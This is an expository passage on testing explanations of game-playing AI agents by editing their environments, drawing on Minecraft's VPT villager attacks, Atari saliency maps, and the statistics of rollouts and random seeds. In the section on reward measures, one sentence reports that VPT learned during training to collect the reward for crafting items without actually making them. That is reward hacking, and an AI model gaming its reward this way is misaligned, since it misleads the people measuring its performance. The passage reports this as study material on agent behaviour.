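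Agents with a memory retain observations from before the edit. Even a simple Atari agent usually receives the last four frames together, so if an enemy is moved mid-game, the next few observations show it in both places. VPT can see the last 128 frames, about six seconds, and a language model may see its whole conversation. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method, which repeatedly edits the same game, would not work well for agents with memory. The researcher can start a new rollout for each edit, or let the agent run until the old frames have left its memory before measuring its behavior. Clearing the memory mid-game is riskier, because a blank memory halfway through a game is also unusual for the agent.

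Finally, an edit may remove only one of two redundant cues. The behaviour then stays the same, just as wiping out one of two coins left network B's output unchanged. The researcher should therefore remove each cue alone and then both together, but it is sometimes hard to work out what the other cue might be. Jucys and colleagues investigated how VPT keeps track of its stage in a long task. It could use the tools displayed at the bottom of the screen, but it still performed well when they moved the tools to other slots, or to parts of the inventory that are visible only when the menu is open. They think it probably also uses its memory of past frames. To remove both cues, a researcher would have to hide the tools and clear the memory, which would create a very unusual scene.

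### The objection that the edited scene is merely unfamiliar

Even an edit that changes only one thing may create a scene that is out of distribution, meaning unlike anything the agent met in training. If the agent then behaves differently, it might have depended on the thing that changed, or it might have reacted badly to any unfamiliar scene.

Witty and colleagues provide the best evidence that this is a serious worry. They took an agent trained on Amidar and filled in a single stretch of line before the game began. This should have helped slightly, since the agent had less left to do, but its reward fell about tenfold. A researcher testing the claim that the agent relies on that stretch being empty would have seen strong confirmation, even though nobody would explain the agent's ordinary play that way. The problem is not limited to Amidar. When Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues tested agents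 on modified versions of 15 JAXtari games, with changes ranging from new colours to new rules, scores usually fell and rarely improved.

A change in behaviour after an edit is weak evidence for an explanation if the change is almost as likely under a rival explanation. Suppose a researcher thinks that an agent either uses a particular cue or reacts badly to anything new, and considers the two equally likely. Removing the cue changes the behaviour with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. By Bayes' rule, seeing a change then raises the probability that the agent uses the cue from 0.5 to only 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53.

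An unfamiliar environment can also make a true explanation look false. For example, an agent that steers by a landmark might fail to recognise it against a new background.

Control edits can help address this problem. Suppose the agent's behavior doesn't change after an equally unfamiliar control edit. An agent that uses the cue and is otherwise steady would produce this pair of results with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a fragile agent would do so with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The probability that the explanation is correct rises to about 0.84. But this assumes that the two edits are equally unfamiliar to the network. There is no agreed way to measure that, and the single stretch of line in Amidar shows that counting changed pixels is not enough. Using several different control edits is therefore safer than using one.

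It also helps to predict a specific new behaviour instead of a loss of performance. When Tinbergen moved the pine cones, his wasps flew to the sham nest instead of just getting lost. Confusion rarely produces an organised response in the predicted place, so it is hard to explain why a confused agent would follow a moved object to several new positions. This argument does not apply when the explanation predicts only that a behaviour will stop, for example that the robot will not turn in without the sign. It is also weak when the predicted behaviour is what the agent does by default. An agent that always runs to the right will appear to follow any object that a researcher moves further right.

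Another option is to avoid unfamiliar scenes. Witty and colleagues divide the valid states of a game into those the agent normally visits, those it could reach by playing differently, and those that no sequence of actions can reach from the usual start. The pre-filled line in Amidar belongs to the last group. To produce reachable but unusual states, they suggest making the agent take a few random actions, or starting it from a point that a person or another agent reached. These states obey all the rules of the original game, though a trained agent may never have seen them. A greater limitation is that reachable states cannot separate two cues that always occur together in the original game. The matched pairs of real cases that Mayne and colleagues use for language models have the same limitation.

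A drop in score after an edit may reflect poor adaptation rather than a misguided policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) accepts this objection and partly answers it by mostly using edits that make games easier, which people handle without trouble. If an agent fails at an easier version, it has not learned the task in the general way its scores suggested. But an easier game can be just as unfamiliar to the agent as a harder one, so the failure alone doesn't identify the cue the agent was using.

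Researchers can also vary the factor during training, for example by retraining a CoinRun agent with the coin in random places, so that the edited scenes are no longer out of distribution. However, the result then applies to the retrained agent, which may have learned to use different cues because it was trained differently.

For agents that estimate their future reward, there is a further check. Witty and colleagues measure the value estimate error,

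VEE(s) = v̂(s) − v(s)

where v̂(s) is the reward the network predicts from state s and v(s) is the reward it goes on to earn on average. If the error is small in ordinary states and large after an edit, the network is misjudging the new scene, and the researcher should be slower to blame the particular cue. A small error is only mildly reassuring, because in some agents a separate part of the network chooses the actions. Most language-model agents have no such estimate to check.

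How much the objection matters also depends on the claim. Someone who says "this agent heads for the coin" is usually predicting what it will do in new places. If it runs past a coin there, the prediction was wrong, whether the agent had a different goal or was confused. The objection has more force against claims about which cue the agent used in training. It is hardest to answer when two cues always appeared together in training and the explanation predicts only that a behaviour will stop. This is true of the engineers' first test, because the robot has never seen the opening without its sign. If it drives past, they can't tell from that edit alone whether it relies on the sign or was confused by the bare wall.

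## Measuring the response: the Minecraft agent that attacks villagers

When Jucys and colleagues fenced in a Minecraft villager under some leaves, the agent VPT punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of rollouts. The outcome varied in the same scene because VPT's actions are partly random. The explanation that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk predicts an attack but not how often one happens, and we can conclude little from the 30% figure without knowing how often VPT attacks other things.

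### An agent that learned from videos

The AI company OpenAI developed VPT, which Baker, Akkaya and colleagues describe in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). The researchers gathered about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, but the videos don't record which keys the players pressed. So they recorded the keys and mouse movements of paid players for about 2,000 hours, and trained a second network to infer the actions from the pictures. They used its predictions to label the internet videos, then trained VPT to predict a player's next action from the frames so far. Finally, they fine-tuned VPT with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe.

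VPT receives the same screen image as a human player and chooses keys and mouse movements 20 times a second. To collect a single log, it must choose the attack action 60 times in a row, which takes three seconds. OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games. Newer agents play far better. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that finished the game. But anyone can download VPT's weights, so researchers can study its internals as well as its behavior.

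### What the attention and saliency maps suggested

VPT's attention selects among the frames in its memory, whereas the attention of the Atari agent described earlier selects among places on the screen. Jucys and colleagues plotted the weights of all 64 attention heads and found that most of the weight went to the last three or four frames and a few older ones. The older frames included one in which a block of dirt had just broken and one in which the game displayed a notice about a new pickaxe. They speculate that the agent uses such frames to track which stage of the task it has reached. Because the weights apply to whole frames, they can't show what the agent takes for a tree.

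Their gradient saliency maps are more relevant. When VPT was chopping, the maps were bright on the tree, and when it saw a tree from a distance, they were brighter on the leaves than on the trunk. In Atrey and colleagues' template, this could become "leaves are salient ⇒ the agent has learned to find trees by their leaves, resulting in attacks on whatever stands below them".

However, Jucys and colleagues got the idea for the villager test from image classifiers, which often recognise objects by incidental features, rather than from a saliency map. They looked for a scene that would expose the same weakness in VPT, and used the saliency maps as an additional check. When VPT faced both a real tree and the villager under leaves, the map was slightly brighter on the real tree. The test is therefore a good example of how to measure a response, but it provides little evidence about how reliable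 attributions are.

### Did VPT take the villager for a tree?

VPT attacked the fenced, brown-clothed villager most of the time. Killing a villager takes about 20 punches, so the 30% kill rate is lower than the attack rate.

This shows that VPT will attack a villager who stands still under leaves and logs, but there are several possible reasons. Baker and colleagues saw VPT hunt animals and kill zombies even before they fine-tuned it, so it may attack a living thing without taking it for wood. It may also have been trying to reach the real logs above the villager. And since VPT often punches the air as it runs around, it might hit anything that happens to be in front of it. Control edits could separate these possibilities:

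| Scene | What it would test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Villager under leaves, free to move | Whether the villager has to stand still | VPT sometimes attacked, then lost interest when the villager ran |
| Fenced villager in clothes of another colour | Whether brown clothes matter | None reported |
| Fenced villager with no leaves or logs | Whether the tree parts matter | None reported |
| Leaves and logs with nothing below | Whether VPT is aiming at the logs | None reported |
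| A sheep in the villager's place | Whether any obstacle will do | None reported |

The results with free-moving villagers suggest that standing still matters, but those scenes also lacked the barriers and the added logs. The published tests don't show whether the villagers' brown clothes contribute to the attacks.

One detail does favour the tree explanation. VPT normally opens its inventory after attacking a tree, and in one rollout it did the same after attacking the villager, although it had collected nothing. A hunting agent would have less reason to do this. But this evidence comes from a single rollout, and an agent aiming at the logs might do it too.

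Another test suggests that VPT does not treat the villager exactly like a tree. Jucys and colleagues blocked every attack to which the network assigned a probability below 99%. VPT still chopped down a real tree, where its attack probability is often above 99.99%, but it left the villager alone. The test was preliminary, and the restricted agent later got stuck trying to dig through grass. Still, the results support the explanation only partly. VPT attacks the villager as predicted, but with a lower probability than it attacks a tree, and the cause of the attack is still unknown.

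A baseline would make the 30% easier to interpret. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured one before testing which of two objects an agent preferred in a small maze. They put an agent in the maze with a yellow line, which it had learned to seek, and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time because the object was in the way, so they treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference for it. For VPT, the baseline would be how often it attacks other things in the same position.

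### Reward, behaviour rates and action probabilities

Reward is easy to record because the game already calculates it. But VPT is rewarded for items. Killing a villager earns nothing and takes only a few seconds, so the attacks would hardly show in VPT's total reward. Jucys and colleagues say that reward often shows only whether an agent still functions, and they cite an earlier experiment by Joseph and colleagues, who disabled one of VPT's attention heads. This clearly changed the network's preference for attacking, but VPT completed its tasks as well as before. Reward can also rise without the behaviour it is supposed to measure. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), VPT learned during training to collect the reward for crafting items without making them.

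The rate of a behaviour, such as the share of rollouts in which VPT attacks the villager, is closer to what the explanation predicts, but it leaves out everything the researcher didn't decide to count. In about 100 rollouts from an identical start, Jucys and colleagues gave VPT a choice between two villagers under leaves, equally far to its left and right. It went left and right about equally often, but in several rollouts it ran past both villagers to trees further away, and in one it turned around and went the opposite way. A count of left and right turns could easily have missed these exceptions, even though the runs to the trees bear directly on whether VPT can tell a villager under leaves from a real tree. Averaging the directions would be worse, because the left and right turns would cancel out and look like movement straight ahead.

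Measuring rates is also slow, because one VPT rollout takes about 15 minutes of processor time. For most of their experiments on the network, Jucys and colleagues therefore compared action probabilities on fixed frames. They recorded 15 seconds of play, or 300 frames, in which VPT ran to the villager, attacked and then looked up to chop the logs. The same frames always gave the same probabilities, so there was no noise to average out. They then set each of the network's 8,192 attention outputs to zero, one at a time, at every frame. Removing a single output noticeably changed the attack probability only at moments when that probability was not already near 0% or 100%.

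The same measure would work for the missing control edits. A researcher could render the scene with brown clothes and with white clothes, and compare the attack probabilities on the first frame of each. This would take seconds and avoid the need for hundreds of rollouts.

However, recorded frames don't respond to the agent. If an edit makes VPT turn slightly to the left, the next recorded frame still shows the old view, so the researcher can't see where the turn would have led. It can also be hard to tell how much a change in probability matters. For example, VPT must attack for 60 frames in a row to collect a log. If its probability of attacking falls only slightly on every frame, from 99.99% to 99%, the chance of attacking for all 60 frames falls from 0.9999⁶⁰ ≈ 99% to 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55%.

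Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), can make such changes visible because they magnify differences near both 0% and 100%. In this example they fall from 9.2 to 4.6. Jucys and colleagues repeated their analysis with log probabilities and found almost the same pattern, but log probabilities magnify only differences near 0%. Removing some outputs may therefore have had effects near 100% that neither published scale would show.

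A sensible approach is to use action probabilities to find promising edits cheaply, then measure the behaviour itself in full rollouts.

### How many rollouts are enough?

Jucys and colleagues learned early on that a few rollouts can be misleading. They gave VPT an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore, which was worth 20 times as much reward as the tree. VPT chose the tree in the first rollout and the diamonds in the second.

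In another test, they gave VPT enough logs at the start to make a crafting table. On the first try, before they had started recording, VPT opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went off to find trees. They wanted a video of this behavior, but it took over 500 more rollouts before it happened again. In most of the others, VPT used the logs sensibly.

If a behaviour happens once in 500 rollouts, the chance of seeing it on the first try is only 0.2%. But researchers notice any odd behaviour, and an agent can have many. If VPT had 100 independent odd habits, each this rare, the chance of seeing at least one in the first rollout would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. Ruling out a particular habit takes many more rollouts, because 30 rollouts would include a 1-in-500 behaviour only 6% of the time. For a 95% chance of seeing it, a researcher needs about 1,500 rollouts, or 375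 hours of processor time for VPT.

More common behaviours need fewer rollouts, but still more than one might expect. Suppose a researcher runs n rollouts with the leaves and n without, and VPT attacks about half the time in both conditions. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the two rates is then approximately

1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n)

| Rollouts per condition | Margin on one rate | Margin on the difference |
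|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | ±44 points |
| 30 | ±18 points | ±25 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±14 points |
| 390 | ±5 points | ±7 points |

With 30 rollouts per condition, an observed drop of 20 percentage points after removing the leaves could easily be chance.

A researcher who wants to detect a difference of a given size should plan for more rollouts than the margin alone suggests. With about 190 rollouts per condition, the margin is 10 points. But if the true difference is also 10 points, the observed difference will exceed the margin only about half the time. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The number of rollouts per condition is then

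n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and d is the difference between them. For rates of 45% and 55%, n is about 390. For VPT, the two conditions together would take 195 hours of processor time. A 30-point difference around the same midpoint needs only about 40 rollouts per condition, so it helps to design edits that should have large effects.

Few researchers run this many trials. *PhAIL* (2026) found that tests of robot policies most commonly used 10 to 20. *Physical AI* (2026) calculated that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy.

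The simple margin breaks down when a behaviour is very rare or very common. If VPT attacks in 0 of 10 rollouts, the formula for a single rate gives a margin of zero, as if 10 rollouts could prove that it never attacks. The Wilson interval avoids this. For an observed rate p̂ and z = 1.96, it runs between

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the results for 10 trials. The interval for 0 of 10 is 0% to 28%, and for 3 of 10 it is 11% to 60%. Jucys and colleagues don't say how many rollouts their figure of roughly 30% is based on. With 100 rollouts, the interval would be about 22% to 40%.

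All these calculations assume that the rollouts are a fair sample of the situations the explanation covers. Running 390 rollouts in one clearing gives a precise rate only for that clearing. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar point that the number of objects matters more than the number of attempts when testing whether a robot can handle unfamiliar objects. Testing a claim about villagers under leaves requires many different villagers, trees and landscapes.

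### Shared seeds and repeated attempts

Different landscapes add noise, because the villager may be easier to reach in some than in others. A researcher can reduce this noise by using the same random seeds in both conditions, so that each rollout with leaves is paired with one without leaves in the same world. As with branches from a saved state, both rollouts in a pair can also use the same random numbers for the agent.

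The researcher then compares the two members of each pair. Let a be the share of pairs in which VPT attacks only when there are leaves, and b the share in which it attacks only when there are none. The difference between the two attack rates is a − b. As *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) explains for a similar comparison, pairs with the same outcome contribute nothing to the difference. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, checks whether the pairs with different outcomes go one way more often than chance would explain.

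Suppose VPT attacks in 50% of rollouts with leaves and 40% without. If the two rollouts in a pair are independent, they disagree half the time, and the test needs about 390 pairs for 80% power. If shared seeds reduce disagreement to 14% of pairs, with an attack only with leaves in 12% (a) and only without leaves in 2% (b), the difference is still 10 points, but about 110 pairs are enough.

Sharing a random seed helps less once the paired runs diverge. After VPT has turned left in one world and right in its copy, the same random numbers apply to different views. The problem is worse for language-model agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents in various configurations, ten times on each of 500 software problems, for 60,000 runs in total. Even the runs at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely token, diverged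 because of small rounding differences and the way servers process requests together, typically within the first 1% of the text.

In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, until the model wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. It then looked in different places, and only the second run solved the problem. Over the whole benchmark, the lowest and highest scores from ten runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A researcher can still give both conditions the same tasks and files, but has to run each task several times.

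Testing many edits makes a false alarm more likely. If a researcher tests 20 edits that make no difference, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 20 edits, the threshold for each falls to 0.25%, and detecting a 10-point difference takes about 740 rollouts per condition instead of 390.

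It often takes less work to try many edits briefly, then retest the most promising one on new seeds. Only the new rollouts should count as evidence, since the researcher chose the edit because its first results looked good. Jucys and colleagues did the exploratory part of this work, and they ask readers to treat their behavioural tests as anecdotes rather than proof.

### One trained agent or 140?

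More rollouts of VPT can only provide evidence about VPT. Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat" and expect that retraining VPT from different random starting weights might change how it treats the villager. They also briefly tried STEVE-1, an agent that other researchers made by training VPT to follow instructions. When told to chop trees, it ran to a village house and spent several minutes demolishing it. This suggests similar mistakes may be common, but it doesn't show how common they are.

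Earlier work gave them good reason to worry. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing one starting weight by the smallest amount a computer can store made trained networks vary about as much as any other source of randomness did. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) measured a similar effect in image classifiers. After long training, two networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of test images, and two with the same seeds but a 0.1% change to one weight disagreed on 5.14%.

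Agents can also do equally well in training but behave differently in unfamiliar scenes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 maze agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. They then offered each agent a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, although most could still find their way around the maze. Among another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who studied only that agent would have been wrong to assume that the other 511 behaved the same way.

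In 2026, *MultiSTEVE-1s* tested this on VPT itself, using the STEVE-1 training procedure to make 140 versions that follow instructions. The training settings stayed fixed and only the randomness varied. Some versions differed at the start by a single bit in one weight, while others had entirely different starting weights for the fine-tuning and different training data. The single-bit versions behaved almost as differently from one another as the fully randomised ones.

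The villager attacks recurred, but their frequency varied widely between agents. In one setting, one agent killed villagers less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50% of the time, although the two were similarly capable at ordinary tasks. The original 30% rate therefore applies to only one agent, and a researcher who had started with a different one might have seen almost no attacks.

The inside of the network was more stable in some respects, since several attention heads that researchers had already identified in VPT kept their roles after the fine-tuning. But how strongly those heads attended to the same important frame could vary substantially between agents. Finding a familiar head in a new agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent will treat villagers the same way.

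Comparisons between agents also need enough rollouts. Imagine 140 identical agents that each kill the villager 25% of the time. If a researcher tests each of them 20 times, the lowest observed rate will be about 5% and the highest about 50%, just by chance. With 100 rollouts each, the range shrinks to about 14% to 37%. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot policies, divides the observed spread by the spread expected from chance. A ratio of 1 means that the training runs differ no more than chance would predict, and a larger ratio suggests real differences.

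Testing more agents usually supports a claim about a training method better than running more rollouts of each agent. Suppose the true rates of different agents average 30%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A researcher who runs 400 rollouts of one agent will estimate that average with a standard error of about 15 points, nearly all of it due to the choice of agent. Running 40 rollouts of each of ten agents reduces the standard error to about 5 points with the same total number of rollouts.

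However, all 140 agents started from VPT, so they share what it had already learned from videos. Comparing them shows how much the villager attacks vary after further training, but not whether a second VPT, trained from scratch, would attack villagers at all.

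## Saliency claims about Atari agents, tested by changing the game

Unlike Jucys and colleagues, Atrey and colleagues started from saliency maps. They watched one agent play Breakout and another play Amidar, with the maps overlaid on the game, and wrote down three explanations that the maps seemed to support. They then tested these explanations by changing the games in Toybox. Both agents had learned for 40 million steps with A2C, which trains one network to output both a policy and a value estimate.

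The tests assume that if a trained network has learned to recognise an object, the object should stay salient when a researcher moves it, because the network no longer changes. Atrey and colleagues therefore mostly measured saliency, by averaging the saliency map over a box around the object. They also recorded how well the agent played, but only in the second of their three experiments.

### Aiming at tunnels in Breakout

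Strong Breakout players dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball up it. The ball bounces between the ceiling and the top of the wall and breaks many bricks. Greydanus and colleagues found that their agent's value map became bright at the far left of the wall within 20 frames and stayed bright for the next 70. Nikulin and colleagues saw their agent's attention settle on the end of a tunnel as soon as the tunnel was complete, and took this as a sign that the agent meant to shoot the ball through it. In Atrey and colleagues' template, the explanation is that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to hit the ball there.

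They first shifted the bricks sideways and left everything else in place. The tunnel became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, its distance from the tunnel could have affected the result, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left. Then they mirrored the bricks alone, followed by the bricks, ball and paddle together. None of these edits preserved the saliency around the tunnel.

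So the map's brightness there depended on the tunnel's location on the screen, not only on its presence or its position relative to the ball and paddle. This refutes the idea that the bright patch marks tunnels in general, but it doesn't show that the agent fails to aim at them, because Atrey and colleagues did not measure where the ball went. An agent that had dug nearly all its tunnels on one side during training might aim well only on that side.

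To test whether the agent aims at the tunnel, a researcher could save the game as the ball approaches the paddle, move the tunnel in one copy, and compare how often the ball enters the tunnel in each copy. The baseline would be how often the ball reaches the same spot when the wall has no tunnel.

### Using the score as a guide in Amidar

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. This surprised Atrey and colleagues, because a person doesn't need the score to play. They suggested that the agent might have learned that a rising score is associated with reward, or that it might use the score as an index to a memorised list of moves, since Amidar unfolds the same way every time. They combined these ideas into the hypothesis that the agent uses the score to find its way around the board and so follows similar paths in each game.

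They edited the score in four ways and ran 50 samples over the first 1,000 steps of the game. At each step they recorded the total reward so far and the average saliency of the score display. The table gives the correlation r between the changes in reward and saliency relative to an unedited game. r would be 1 if the two always rose and fell together, and 0 if they were unrelated.

| Edit to the displayed score | r, object maps | r, perturbation maps |
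|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
| Change to a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fix at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Start at 3,000 and subtract 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

All four edits changed the total reward, usually because the agent died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its usual pattern. Even the strongest correlation in the table accounts for less than 8% of the variation (0.274² ≈ 0.075).

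The paper describes the correlations for object maps as statistically insignificant in all but one case, but its appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. A p-value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if there were really none. These p-values are probably too low, because the calculation assumes that the 1,000 steps are independent observations, but a running total barely changes from one step to the next. Some of the correlation may also come from how the researchers handled deaths. When an agent died, they froze its reward and set its saliency to zero, which moves both measures away from their values in the unedited game at the same time.

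Atrey and colleagues found that the saliency maps looked much the same whether the agent did well or badly, which supports their conclusion that saliency doesn't determine behaviour. But steady saliency is not evidence against their hypothesis about the score. A driver who relies on a speedometer looks at it at every speed, and an agent that relies on the score should be sensitive to the display whatever number it shows. Their own method treats similar saliency after an edit as support for an explanation.

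The agent's reward changed when the displayed score was edited, so the display does affect how the agent plays. But the results are evidence against the idea that the agent uses the score to look up entries in a memorised list. If it did, a fixed score would make it look up the same entry repeatedly, which should greatly harm its play. Yet the edits that Atrey and colleagues single out for degrading performance are the two that made the score jump around.

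The jumping number may simply have disrupted the network. Small edits can do this; Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent lost most of its reward when they filled in one stretch of line. Atrey and colleagues didn't test for this with a control edit, such as a changing number elsewhere on the screen. They also didn't compare the paths the agent took, although their hypothesis was about those paths.

### Noticing nearby enemies in Amidar

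Enemies seemed brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player, so the third hypothesis is that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and therefore avoids them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded each enemy's saliency and distance from the player over 1,000 frames of an ordinary game. Then they moved salient enemies nearer and farther at each step and measured the saliency again. In the table, a negative correlation between distance and saliency means that nearer enemies are more salient, as the hypothesis predicts.

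| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemies moved | Perturbation maps, ordinary play | Perturbation maps, enemies moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 (probably −0.030) | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 looks like a misprint. The paper reports a p-value of 0.35, which fits a correlation of −0.030 over 1,000 frames, whereas −0.298 would have a p-value close to zero.

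Atrey and colleagues write that there is clearly no correlation in ordinary play, and they present the case as a warning that people see patterns where there are none. But their measurements do show some correlation, so whoever noticed the pattern was not simply imagining it. In the object maps, enemy 4 was significantly brighter when nearer, while enemy 3 was significantly brighter when farther away. In the perturbation maps, all five enemies were significantly brighter when nearer. The effect is weak, and the p-values again overstate the certainty because neighbouring frames are so similar.

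When the researchers moved the enemies, nearly all the correlations fell to about zero. This could mean that distance was never the cause. Amidar's enemies follow a fixed timetable, so an enemy might come close to the player at the points in the game where the network is sensitive to it for some other reason.

However, the data from the edited games are too noisy to establish this. For enemy 4 in the object maps, saliency fell by 0.008 per unit of distance in ordinary play and by 0.011 after the edits, so the estimated effect didn't shrink. The p-value after the edits is 0.75, which implies a standard error of about 0.034 and a 95% interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.06. That range includes both zero and the original slope.

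The results for the other maps are inconclusive. In the perturbation maps, enemy 1 became brighter when the researchers moved it closer (p = 0.01), but one such result among ten tests is weak evidence. For the Jacobian maps, the paper lists zero for every slope, correlation and p-value after the edits. If distance had no effect, the p-values would usually be well above zero, so it is more likely that the saliency didn't vary or the calculation failed.

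Unlike these measurements, the experiment by Tosch and colleagues tests whether an agent avoids enemies. Without jumps, their Amidar agent died quickly near enemies that were off their usual schedule. It may not have been the same agent, but this result is better evidence against the third hypothesis than anything in the saliency data.

### Hint pixels: a cue the researchers planted

In all three experiments, nobody knew beforehand what the agent used. Greydanus and colleagues had earlier set up a case where they had good reason to think they knew. They added a row of pixels to the top of each frame, with one pixel lit to show the most probable action of a strong "expert" agent. They then trained new agents to predict the expert's actions. These agents could play well by copying the hint. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to learn from the game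 itself.

Greydanus and colleagues stopped training after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline. They could not distinguish the two kinds of agent by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games they tried, and showed the hint-trained agents focusing on the hint pixels.

They also asked 31 students to watch one agent of each kind play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and to say which agent had the more robust strategy.

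| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The control agent (correct) | 11 (35.5%) | 18 (58.1%) |
| The agent with real hints | 15 (48.4%) | 8 (25.8%) |
| Can't tell | 5 (16.1%) | 5 (16.1%) |

Without the maps, 21 of the students thought the hint-trained agent mainly used the ball, and with the maps, 21 chose the hint pixels. The maps helped, although 13 students still failed to pick the control agent. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the agents a second time.

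This is good evidence that a saliency map can expose a shortcut, but the task was easier than explaining the Amidar agent. The hints were always in the same place, had no role in the game and gave the right answer every time. The explanation was also simpler, since it covered only which pixels the agent used, not its aims or plans.

Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agents relied on the hints from how they had trained the agents, and did not change the hints afterwards. The saliency maps sometimes also highlighted the ball, so the agents may have used both. Lighting the hint pixel for a wrong action would show how far an agent follows a hint that conflicts with the game.

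### What later studies tested

Most later studies compare saliency methods without changing the game. In *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) judged six gradient-based methods by eye on Breakout and Seaquest. One agent was scoring well, but the maps showed strong, chaotic gradients in the part of its network that estimates value. This led the researchers to two mistakes in how they had connected the layers. A researcher can check an explanation of this kind by reading the code, without editing the game.

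Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that a hypothesis could fail in the experiments of Atrey and colleagues either because the map misrepresents the network or because the person looking at it misread it. They examined the maps without relying on a person's reading of them, running two computational tests on agents for four games with 1,000 states from each.

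In the first test, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting with the output layer, and checked whether the map changed. The maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' blur method changed little when the output layer became random, although that layer most directly affects the choice of action. This happened because the method's formula adds up changes across all actions. When they scored only the chosen action, the maps depended much more on the learned weights. A perturbation map can therefore stay much the same while the agent's decisions change completely, which may partly explain why the perturbation maps hardly changed in response to the edited scores in Amidar.

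The second test starts from an image in which every pixel is black or random. It uncovers about 1.2% of the pixels at a time, beginning with those the map ranks highest, and records how quickly the network's output recovers. None of the five methods did well on every version of this test. In two games, random maps scored slightly better than all five on one version, though the margins were tiny compared with the variation between states. The best method also depended on the question being asked. In Ms. Pac-Man, most methods often highlighted the score, which helps to predict future reward. SARFA, a method that isolates the choice of action, did not highlight the score in any of the maps the researchers examined.

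*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) is a similar benchmark with five saliency methods for Breakout and Pong. It masks or disturbs the inputs in recorded frames and measures how the network's output changes. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers commonly test explanations by removing whatever the explanation marks as critical and measuring how much performance drops. Such tests can show that a saliency map ranks pixels well, but they can't show that a claim like "the agent aims at tunnels" is true.

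The study by Beylier and colleagues is the closest to the Toybox experiments. They trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms and calculated what share of the saliency fell on each object. Two of the algorithms, DQN and QR-DQN, choose actions by estimating their future reward, and about 60% of their agents' saliency fell on the bricks. The other two, A2C and PPO, train a policy directly, and about 20% of their agents' saliency fell on the bricks. If these shares reflect what the agents use, changing the bricks should hurt the DQN and QR-DQN agents more.

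The researchers changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

Δr = (reward after the edit − reward before) / reward before

During training, Δr approached −1 for DQN and QR-DQN agents, meaning they lost almost all their reward, but stayed near 0 for A2C and PPO agents. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which changed a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any group, so the DQN agents' loss of reward wasn't simply a reaction to any new colour. Three other saliency methods also showed the heavy reliance on bricks.

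The prediction that the agents depend on how the bricks look could easily have failed, but it held. It is narrower than the prediction about tunnels. The result also shows why testing a single algorithm is risky. Atrey and colleagues used only A2C, and their Breakout hypothesis was about bricks, which Beylier and colleagues' A2C agents hardly relied on. A DQN agent might have reacted quite differently to a moved tunnel.

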